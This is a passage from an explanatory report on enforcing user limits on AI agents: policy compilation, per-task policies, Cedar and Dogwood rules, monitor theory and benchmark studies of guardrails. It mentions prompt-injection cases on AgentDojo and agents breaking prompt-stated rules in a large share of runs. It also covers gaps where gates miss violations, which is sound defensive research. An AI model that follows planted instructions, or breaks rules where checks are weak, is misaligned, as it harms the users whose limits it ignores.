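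AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a one-page policy for each group of tasks. They revised the banking policy after the first version got in the way of legitimate work, and they designed two more predicates knowing what the other tasks were. An organisation that adopted NOMOS would probably need to make similar adjustments.

Someone also has to check for clauses the compiler skipped. It proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. The gate does not enforce a clause that has no rule, and nobody gets a warning when the agent violates it.

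### Policies written for each task

Compiling a policy once suits a company whose rules change slowly, but is less suited to a personal assistant that gets a different request every hour, each needing different tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a new policy for every task. The policy lists the tool calls the task needs, with conditions on their arguments, and the harness blocks any call the policy doesn't allow.

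The agent may discover along the way that it needs more. Suppose the user asks it to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a policy that also allows Slack messages. Progent then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the harness accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

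A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this. An update that adds Slack fails the check, so it needs approval. A later update that restricts Slack messages to one recipient passes. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose an update that allows emailing the inbox to a stranger, that update also fails.

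With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the harness automatically approved every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

The solver compares policies with each other, not with what the user wrote, so if the first policy wrongly allows email to outsiders, later policies can keep allowing it and still pass. A standing constraint therefore belongs in what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, which a person writes. The harness checks the generic policy first, and no task policy can override its prohibitions.

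Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their own model. Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill, including "pay the bill, like last month". That request did not name an account, so the model had no recipient to put in the policy. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, but the explanation is convincing, because a policy can't be more specific than the information the model had when writing it.

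Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), takes a similar approach. A model writes a policy from the user's request and other information the developer trusts, such as file names and known email addresses. The model isn't given the contents of incoming email, so an attacker can't use an email to influence the policy. But without those contents, the model can't predict what the agent will need for a request like "carry out the tasks in my manager's email".

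Conseca attaches a plain-language reason to each condition, and a developer can ask the user to approve both before the agent starts. A user who reads only the reason could approve a condition that doesn't enforce it. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to answer urgent work email, and the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users. But the condition printed in the paper only checks whether "@work.com" appears somewhere in the address, so it would also allow mail to eve@work.com.attacker.net, which is outside the company.

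In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 without any policy. Conseca blocked a planted request to forward security emails in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails.

Writing a policy for each task also takes time and gives the model a new chance to make a mistake. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) avoids this by having a model help developers draft policies for different situations in advance. The system selects and checks these policies while the agent runs.

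### Cedar and Dogwood at Amazon

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a version of this translation as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write rules in plain language, and the product converts them to Cedar, an open-source language for permissions.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the process. A model drafts the Cedar rules, and software checks that every tool and argument they mention exists. A second program then turns the rules into logical formulas and looks for mistakes such as these:

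- A rule that can never allow anything, because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.
- A rule that allows everything, because it accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.
- A permission that has no effect, because it allows refunds under $100 to gold members while another rule forbids them all refunds under $500.

The program can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an author adds a condition to an exception, which lets more orders through even though it looks like a restriction. These comparisons are exact, and few people would do them reliably by eye. But they can't show that a rule matches the sentence it came from. If the model wrote example.org instead of example.com in the ban on outside email, the rule would still be logically sound. AWS reports that feeding the errors back to the model makes its rules much more accurate, but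 gives no figures.

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it can't express a running total or a required earlier step (InfoQ, 2026). AWS added a second language, Dogwood, for rules about what has already happened in a session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how much such a rule can depend on one word. A bank wants to block a transfer if the total "transferred" in 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The bank's wording doesn't specify whether failed transfers count, and the model's translation counts every attempt.

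The same choice would change how Maya's $100 limit works. After an $80 order and a blocked $60 order, a gate that counts only completed purchases would still allow a $20 order. If attempts count, the blocked order uses up the rest of the limit, and the gate blocks the $20 order too. AWS points out that counting attempts is safer, but Maya probably didn't mean her limit to work that way.

The Dogwood tool splits a document into single rules and sets aside any that the language can't express, so that the model doesn't turn them into rules that look valid but do the wrong thing. It shows each finished rule beside its original sentence. AWS warns that its checks don't show whether a rule means what its author intended, and leaves that decision to the person responsible for the document. Customers can first run a rule in the log-only mode described in AWS's *Temporal policies* to see which calls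 it would block.

### When a sentence and a rule agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, proposes a standard for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. The sentence N and the formal rule P must lead to the same decision on every action in every state the system can reach:

for every reachable state s and action a: N allows a in s if and only if P allows a in s

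A rule can be too narrow and allow something the sentence forbids, or too broad and block something it permits.

Software can evaluate P, but N has no definite answer until someone chooses a reading. Before Maya answered the question about contractors, it was unclear whether "never email anyone outside the company" covered them. A model can guess which reading she meant, but then the check is only as reliable as the guess.

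In the NOMOS tests, the measured rate of policy violations depended heavily on how one ambiguous clause was read. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. If each change needs its own "yes", the agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the figure is 36.8%. Yu and colleagues also had a Claude model review 160 of the calls, and it disagreed with their checker on 77. They attribute 43 of these disagreements to different readings of the confirmation clause and 30 to mistakes by Claude.

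The position paper suggests three ways to make the standard more practical, all of which are open research problems. Developers could define terms such as "sensitive" or "trusted site" in advance, restrict the wording of policies so that models can compare them with rules more reliably, or find translation methods with a known limit on how far a rule can differ from its sentence.

For a single user, a more modest check is to find actions that one plausible reading of the sentence allows and another forbids, and ask about those. Asking "May I email Priya, a contractor with a company address?" clears up more ambiguity than asking "Do you approve this rule?" and takes less effort to answer. Users who approve nearly every permission prompt might approve a rule written as a page of code just as readily.

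### Permissions in plain language

Maya could avoid translation by letting a judge model apply her sentence, as Claude Code's auto mode does. She can write or change a sentence in seconds. A judge may also detect that a calendar invitation reaches an outsider even if no developer put the calendar on a list of tools. Some words in people's instructions, such as "sensitive" or "harmful", depend so much on context that current policy languages can't express them.

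*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons not to rely on this alone. First, the agent's permissions then depend on how a model interprets an ambiguous sentence, and the model may decide differently between runs, as Claude Code's judge did, or when an attacker changes the wording. Second, a developer can prove that a new version of a formal rule allows nothing the old one blocked, which isn't possible when both versions are prose.

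Formal rules still depend on interpretation, but the interpretation happens once, before the agent starts, when a person can inspect the result. Maya can also keep her original sentence in the context and in the judge's instructions while the gate enforces the translated rule. The sentence may help catch a route that the developer missed.

### Wrong rules and wrong decisions

An enforced constraint can fail because of a wrong translation or a wrong enforcement decision. In a wrong translation, the gate applies the rule correctly, but the rule differs from what the user meant. A rule that checks only for example.com, for instance, would let the assistant email a mailing list at that domain that has a client on it. Even if the rule correctly checks that recipients are employees, the gate can make a wrong decision when the directory still lists someone who left last month.

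Translation errors caused nearly all the violations that remained in the NOMOS tests. All three airline violations and 39 of the 40 retail ones occurred because the compiler missed a clause or did not attach a rule to every tool it should cover. In the other retail case, the compiled rules block the call on replay, but the gate allowed it during the live run.

The gate made a clearer mistake in the AgentDojo tests. A rule prohibited the agent from deleting any file that the user had not named. The user asked it to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The gate then let the agent delete file 1, because the number 1 appeared in a numbered list in the user's request. The mistake was in the code that decided whether the user had named a file, so rewriting the policy would not have prevented it.

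## Which constraints can be mechanized and which need judgment

A constraint is mechanizable if a gate can enforce it without a model's judgment at the moment of action. "Never email anyone outside the company" became a rule that code can apply after one question about contractors. No single question would do the same for "don't commit me to anything", because people can commit themselves in more ways than anyone could list.

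### Three tests

A mechanizable constraint has to pass three tests:

1. Its terms are definite enough for code to reach a yes or no in every case. "Outside the company" passes once someone has decided about contractors and mailing lists. "Sensitive" does not pass.
2. The gate can see the facts the rule depends on, and those facts come from somewhere other than the agent.
3. The gate can recognise a violation before the action that causes it runs.

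A constraint can fail one test and pass the others. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), a study of the security rules in public CLAUDE.md files, gives the example "delete the team only after all members have shut down". The terms are clear, but Claude Code's built-in controls can't detect whether the members have shut down.

A check's reliability depends on who writes the facts it reads, which is easy to overlook. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, describes a lending agent that must not set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A check that reads this field would only confirm the agent's own account, because the agent writes the field. Rhodes therefore accepts only "attested" facts, which the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write.

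Whether a constraint can be mechanized doesn't depend on how hard it is for a person to check. Checking forty recipients against a staff directory is tedious for a person, but a program can do it. No fixed check can reliably recognize that "Yes, that works for us" accepts a job, although any colleague could tell at a glance.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

The third test has a precise form, which comes from computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of runs that respect the rule, P is a safety property when:

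for every run σ not in P, there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that no continuation of σ′ is in P

In other words, every violation happens at a definite step, and no later step can repair it. The monitor needs this property because it can check only the steps taken so far. It can't allow a bad beginning that later steps might repair, because the program might stop before they happen.

"Never delete without approval" is a safety property. The agent violates it by deleting an unapproved message, and later approval doesn't undo the violation, so a gate can enforce the rule by blocking the call. "Answer every message eventually" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies it. However long a message has waited, the agent could still answer it later, so there is no step at which a gate could detect a violation.

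Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still choose to do nothing. Similarly, a gate could block the email assistant's other tools until the assistant had answered a message, but it could not make the assistant write the answer.

Other rules fall outside the theory because they depend on what would have happened in a different run. A client file influenced an email if the email would have read differently had the file been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider points out that monitors meant to control the flow of information enforce a stricter rule, which is why the data labels in FORGE, the system that tracks where an agent's information came from, also blocked harmless emails. A stricter rule always enforces the original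 one but may forbid much more, and in the extreme case a gate that blocks everything enforces every safety property.

The theory also implies that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules together, so a developer can write one gate per constraint. The combination blocks any action that one of the monitors forbids, although this may leave the agent with little it can do.

### Deadlines

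A gate can't enforce "Answer every message within 24 hours" by blocking actions. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, because there is a definite moment when it is violated. But the violation happens when time runs out, so there is no action for the gate to block.

Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory. The paper distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login, but it can't enforce a requirement to deliver within three time units of a request. Similarly, a monitor could enforce "after a failed payment, wait an hour before trying again" on the email assistant, but not the 24-hour deadline.

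A monitor can enforce a deadline measured in the agent's steps rather than in hours, because it can block the agent's next step. One example is the rule "Answer each message before opening the next one", though an assistant following it may get stuck on the first difficult message.

### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

A harness can do more than halt the agent. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold actions back while the program runs as if they had gone through, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable, similar to how databases handle transactions.

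Edit automata can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Suppose every batch of archived messages must end with a log entry. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because a batch breaks the rule until the agent writes the entry. An edit automaton can hold the archive calls until the agent writes the entry, then carry out both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable "renewal property", meaning one where an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. During a valid endless run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held back.

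A program can obey the rule "Every resource that the program opens must eventually be closed" without ever reaching a moment when all its resources are closed, because it can always open a second resource before it closes the first. Similarly, if new messages keep arriving before an assistant has answered the old ones, it could eventually answer every message without the inbox ever being clear.

The technique also fails for actions that depend on an outside response. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't falsely report that an email was sent, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

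Inserting actions is more useful here. A harness could send a stock reply to any message still unanswered after 23 hours, which would meet even the 24-hour deadline. We would need the first test to decide whether "Maya has received your message" counts as an answer, and Maya probably wanted a more substantive reply.

### The Carnegie Mellon study of symbolic guardrails

The theory sets outer limits, but it doesn't show how many of the rules people write fall within them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in the benchmarks used to test agents. They call enforcement by code a symbolic guardrail and enforcement by a second model a neural guardrail.

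They first collected 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and checked what each one told the agent.

| What the benchmark states | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No rules | 49 (61%) |
| Only a goal with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) |

When a benchmark doesn't state its rules, its tasks can contradict each other. In one benchmark, the agent passes one task by refusing, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is qualified, and passes another by answering a nearly identical question. The researchers found no single rule that fit both.

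Five benchmarks have verifiable rules for the agent, and all five test agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents have such rules.

The researchers then studied three policies in detail. Two came from benchmarks in that group of five: τ²-bench's airline policy and CAR-bench's rules for an in-car voice assistant. The third was new, because MedAgentBench, which tests a medical records assistant, had no safety policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of its rules, and an automated hazard analysis supplied 38 more. For each rule that the agent could follow or break, the researchers judged whether any of six guardrails could enforce it.

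| Guardrail | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before a cancellation, check that the ticket belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Have code ask the customer to confirm, instead of leaving it to the model |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary |
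| Temporal logic | Block every other tool until the customer has been authenticated |
| Information flow | Keep details of other passengers from reaching the agent |

Code could enforce 74% of the rules overall.

| Policy | Enforceable by code | Share of those that API validation covers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 (82%) | 81% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) | 47% |

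The first four guardrails in the list take little work to build, and they were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. Only five rules, all from the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. Research papers tend to focus on these two more elaborate methods, so the result is encouraging for developers with modest resources.

The rules that resisted were of four kinds:

- Persona and style, such as staying neutral in tone.
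- Bans on fabrication, such as giving no information that didn't come from the user or a tool.
- Procedures, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Code can put tool calls in order, but these steps take place in conversation.
- Rules that need common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

### What the guardrails did to violations and task success

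Hong and colleagues built the guardrails and ran agents with and without them. In both cases, the prompt contained the full policy.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Task success, without guardrails | Task success, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
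| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule. This is weak evidence that guardrails work, because the researchers counted only the rules that the guardrails enforce and used the guardrails to detect violations. The rates without guardrails are more informative. A capable model that could see the rules still broke one in at least a fifth of runs, though a few lines of code would have prevented it.

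Task success, which developers often worry guardrails will reduce, rose in every comparison, although the two airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues read the runs and suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and then tries something permitted, whereas without the block it would have finished with the wrong result.

Narrower tools also reduced violations. When the medical agent could only make general-purpose web requests, it broke a rule in 39% of runs. Giving it eight specific tools reduced this to 23% before any guardrail was added.

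Six of the 16 airline tools needed an extra field, such as the customer's ID, so that code could compare it with the ticket's owner. The agent's model fills in that field, which weakens the guarantee. If the model enters the owner's ID while talking to somebody else, the check passes. The ID is an unattested fact in Rhodes's sense, and a harness that took it from the customer's login would prevent this.

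### How far the 74% goes

The 74% is a share of rules that were already unusually clear. It excludes the 68 benchmarks that had no rules or only vague goals, and four of the five benchmarks with verifiable rules concern customer service. A user who types limits into a chat is unlikely to state them as clearly as an airline's written policy does.

The medical policy had the lowest enforceable share, even though a model wrote it and the researchers had asked that model for verifiable rules. Including it lowered the overall figure, which would otherwise be 59 of 69, or 86%. The researchers also left out of the experiment ten medical rules that they had classed as enforceable, because someone with medical knowledge would have had to supply facts such as the right dosage units.

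Hong and colleagues consider the 74% a lower bound, since other engineers might think of guardrails the team missed. That is fair for these three policies, but the share could be much lower for a general-purpose agent with a shell, which can reach the same result in many ways.

Two studies of coding agents give a better idea of the instructions people write for more open-ended work. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,361 instructions from the CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files of 64 popular projects by the information needed to check each one.

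| What a check would need | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| A record of several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |

Software could therefore observe what 83% of the instructions were about. But only 26.4% of those instructions, or about 22% of the total, spelled out every command and path. Most of the others depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite, and some depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change. Software may also be unable to judge what it can observe. For example, it may be able to read a file but not determine whether a line in it is a customer's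 secret.

Yan examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see whether Claude Code already has built-in controls that enforce their rules in full. It had one for 4.4% of security rules under a strict standard and about 16% under the loosest. For example, a permission rule can block `npm publish`, but it can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release" because it can't detect whether the user is cutting a release. A rule's wording didn't reliably indicate whether such a control existed, and someone who writes "never" in the file gets no warning when nothing enforces it.

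These percentages are consistent. Code could enforce most clearly written rules, but someone has to supply the missing details and write the checks, and products do little of that work for their users.

Checks are easier to write if they can run after the action. For the benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a checker for each of 823 mandatory project rules. These checkers grade finished code, so they don't have to recognise a violation in advance. Checking afterwards is good enough for a naming convention, which the agent can fix before anyone merges the code, but not for an email that has already been sent.

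### Precise rules enforced by prompt

Baracaldo sorts policies by whether their definition is strict or fuzzy and whether their enforcement is hard or soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, as in access control, while soft enforcement relies on a model and can fail. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" for rules that exist only as a request in a prompt.

| | Hard enforcement | Soft enforcement |
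|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | Recommended: remove social security numbers by matching their pattern | "Pretty Please": avoid where a hard mechanism exists |
| Fuzzy definition | Not available until someone makes the definition precise | Acceptable, and often the only option: discourage flattery |

Baracaldo's criticism applies to the top right. A developer can put any policy into a prompt in seconds, however it is defined, and this convenience makes it easy to overlook that nothing guarantees the agent will comply. She doesn't object to describing a rule in the prompt to guide the agent, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement.

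Hong and colleagues' results support her, since every violation in their table broke a rule that the prompt stated and code could have enforced. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a similar result for ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

However, a strict definition satisfies only the first of the three tests. "Answer every message within 24 hours" is precise, but no gate can enforce it by blocking. Putting a precise rule in a prompt is a mistake only if the rule also passes the other two tests.

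### Sorting some constraints

The table applies the tests to the email assistant's four constraints, the liveness example and five constraints for coding agents.

| Constraint | Definite terms? | Visible facts? | Recognisable in advance? | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing until I approve | Yes | Yes, if the harness records approvals | Yes | A gate |
| Never email anyone outside the company | Once Maya has answered about contractors | Yes, with a staff directory | Yes | A gate |
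| Spend no more than $100 | Once she has said whether delivery counts | Yes, if the card issuer supplies the amounts | Yes | A gate or a prepaid card |
| Don't commit me to anything | No | Yes, with access to the whole thread | Yes, by a reader | A judge model, or Maya |
| Answer every message eventually | Roughly | Yes | No | Reminders or a stock reply |
| Never push to main directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A gate |
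| Run the full test suite before committing | Once someone names the command | Yes, with a record of earlier commands | Yes | A gate with a history |
| Don't update dependencies without approval | Yes | Yes, if the harness records approvals | Yes | A gate |
| Never commit secrets | Only for known formats of keys and passwords | Yes, if the check reads the files | Yes | A scanner for known formats, a judge for the rest |
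| Explain your reasoning before changes | No | Yes | Yes, by a reader | A judge, or the prompt alone |

Whether a constraint can be mechanized often depends on the harness. The deletion rule can be mechanized if the harness has an approve button, but not if the only evidence of approval is a sentence in the chat. A developer can therefore make more constraints mechanizable, without rewording them, by recording more facts where the agent can't edit them.

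A constraint can also be partly mechanized, as with "never commit secrets." Code can catch a key in a standard format every time, leaving only the less obvious cases to the judge.

### Rewording a fuzzy constraint

If a constraint fails the first test, the user can replace it with one that passes. Hong and colleagues distinguish stronger and weaker rewordings. For example, a developer could make an agent collect customer details before trip details by splitting the job between two sub-agents that run one after the other. The split is stronger than the original rule and requires redesigning the system.

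Their example of a weaker rewording concerns the ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. The developer could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but the new rule is stricter than the original in one way and looser in another. A customer who asks for "something for my trouble" has made an explicit request but still gets nothing, and the agent can still offer compensation unprompted in a message because the rule blocks only the tools.

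Maya has similar choices for "don't commit me to anything":

| New wording | What code does | Commitments that still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save replies as drafts and let me send them | Blocks the send tool | Only those Maya sends herself | She has to read every reply |
| Send only these three acknowledgements | Compares each reply with a fixed list | "Thanks, received", sent to someone who wrote "reply to accept" | The assistant can't answer any questions |
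| Send nothing that contains a date, a price or "I agree" | Searches the text | "Yes, that works for us" | It blocks "the meeting was on 3 May" |

Only the first is strictly stronger than the original, so only the first is certain to keep the assistant from committing her by email. The third is the least disruptive, but it fails on the kind of reply that worried her.

Rewording a constraint changes what the user asked for, so the user should decide whether to do it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from a user's corrections to a coding agent. Each check must keep the meaning, scope and exceptions of the original rule. The system's compiler creates code checks for simple rules and model-based checks for rules that need interpretation. If it can't validate a check, it keeps a clear rule in the prompt as guidance and leaves an ambiguous rule inactive. This is more honest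 than silently enforcing an easier rule, but users would want to know which of their rules are inactive.

### Can a model do the sorting?

*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in records of agents' actions, recommends explicitly separating the rules that code can check from those that need judgment, and checking each rule accordingly. An organisation with thousands of rules will be tempted to have a model do the sorting. Rhodes tested whether models can sort rules this way.

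He broke rules from six sources into 832 conditions and asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each one. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on regulatory text. No model was consistently the most cautious. For example, GPT-4o classified only 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgment as checkable by code, but among the rules of a working credit agent, it classified 71% of those needing judgment that way, the highest share of the four models.

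On the credit agent's rules, all four models mistakenly sent conditions that needed judgment to code, at rates from 29% to 71%. A newer reasoning model did so at a rate of 92%. These rules name fields and settings, so they look more mechanical than they are. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a condition sent to code by mistake never reaches a judge. The rates rest on only 24 conditions, and the correct answers came from how the rule set was graded, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

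More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. On regulatory text, a decision procedure with worked examples made the models agree far more often, but when models that had disagreed came to agree, they were right only 57.7% of the time. On the credit agent's rules, the procedure didn't reduce disagreement.

Rhodes's alternative is to have a model write the check, then test the check. The check must read only attested facts, change its verdict when those facts change, and give the same verdict when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, this procedure accepted 20, of which three needed judgment. Accepting whatever all four models agreed on accepted 41, seven of them mistakenly. The error rates are nearly the same (15% and 17%), so the tests mainly made the system more selective. For a user with four constraints, a person can do the sorting more quickly and safely.

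### Letting a model supply one fact

Some constraints have parts that code can check and parts that need judgment. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, so in a mixed design a model makes that decision and code does everything else, including counting the days.

For "don't commit me to anything", it could look like this:

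```
before send_email(draft, thread):
    if the user has approved this exact draft:
        return ALLOW
    answer = ask_model("Does this reply accept a task,
                        a deadline or a price?", draft, thread)
    if answer is "no":
        return ALLOW
    return ASK, showing the draft
```

The model checks the draft, and the code uses its answer to determine what happens next. If the model answers "yes" or "unsure", or fails to answer, the code shows Maya the draft. Reviewing a draft because of a wrong "yes" takes her a few seconds, but after a wrong "no" the commitment is sent without her seeing it. The constraint is therefore only as reliable as the model's answer to that one question.

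This is still better than asking a judge whether to allow the email, because a judge can wrongly infer the user's consent, as Anthropic's classifier did. Here the code looks up Maya's approval, so the model doesn't decide whether she consented. A narrow question is also easier to test. Maya or a developer can collect fifty old replies, mark the ones that accept something, and count the model's mistakes.

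*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar division for reviewing the changes that self-improving agents make to themselves. It gives fixed checks the final authority, so the model can't approve a change they have rejected. For Maya, the check that blocks outside email would run first, and the model couldn't override it.

A developer should use the model only for facts that no trusted system can supply. Because the model reads the thread, it is as vulnerable to planted text as a judge would be.

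Asking the model the same question several times is a poor safeguard against misreading. Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times and measured how often its answers matched. The answers were about as consistent for conditions that needed judgment as for those that didn't. For instance, the model gave the same answer every time on whether an agent had advised a customer about restructuring debt, a question that calls for judgment. If the model misreads "Yes, that works for us" once, it may well misread it five times.
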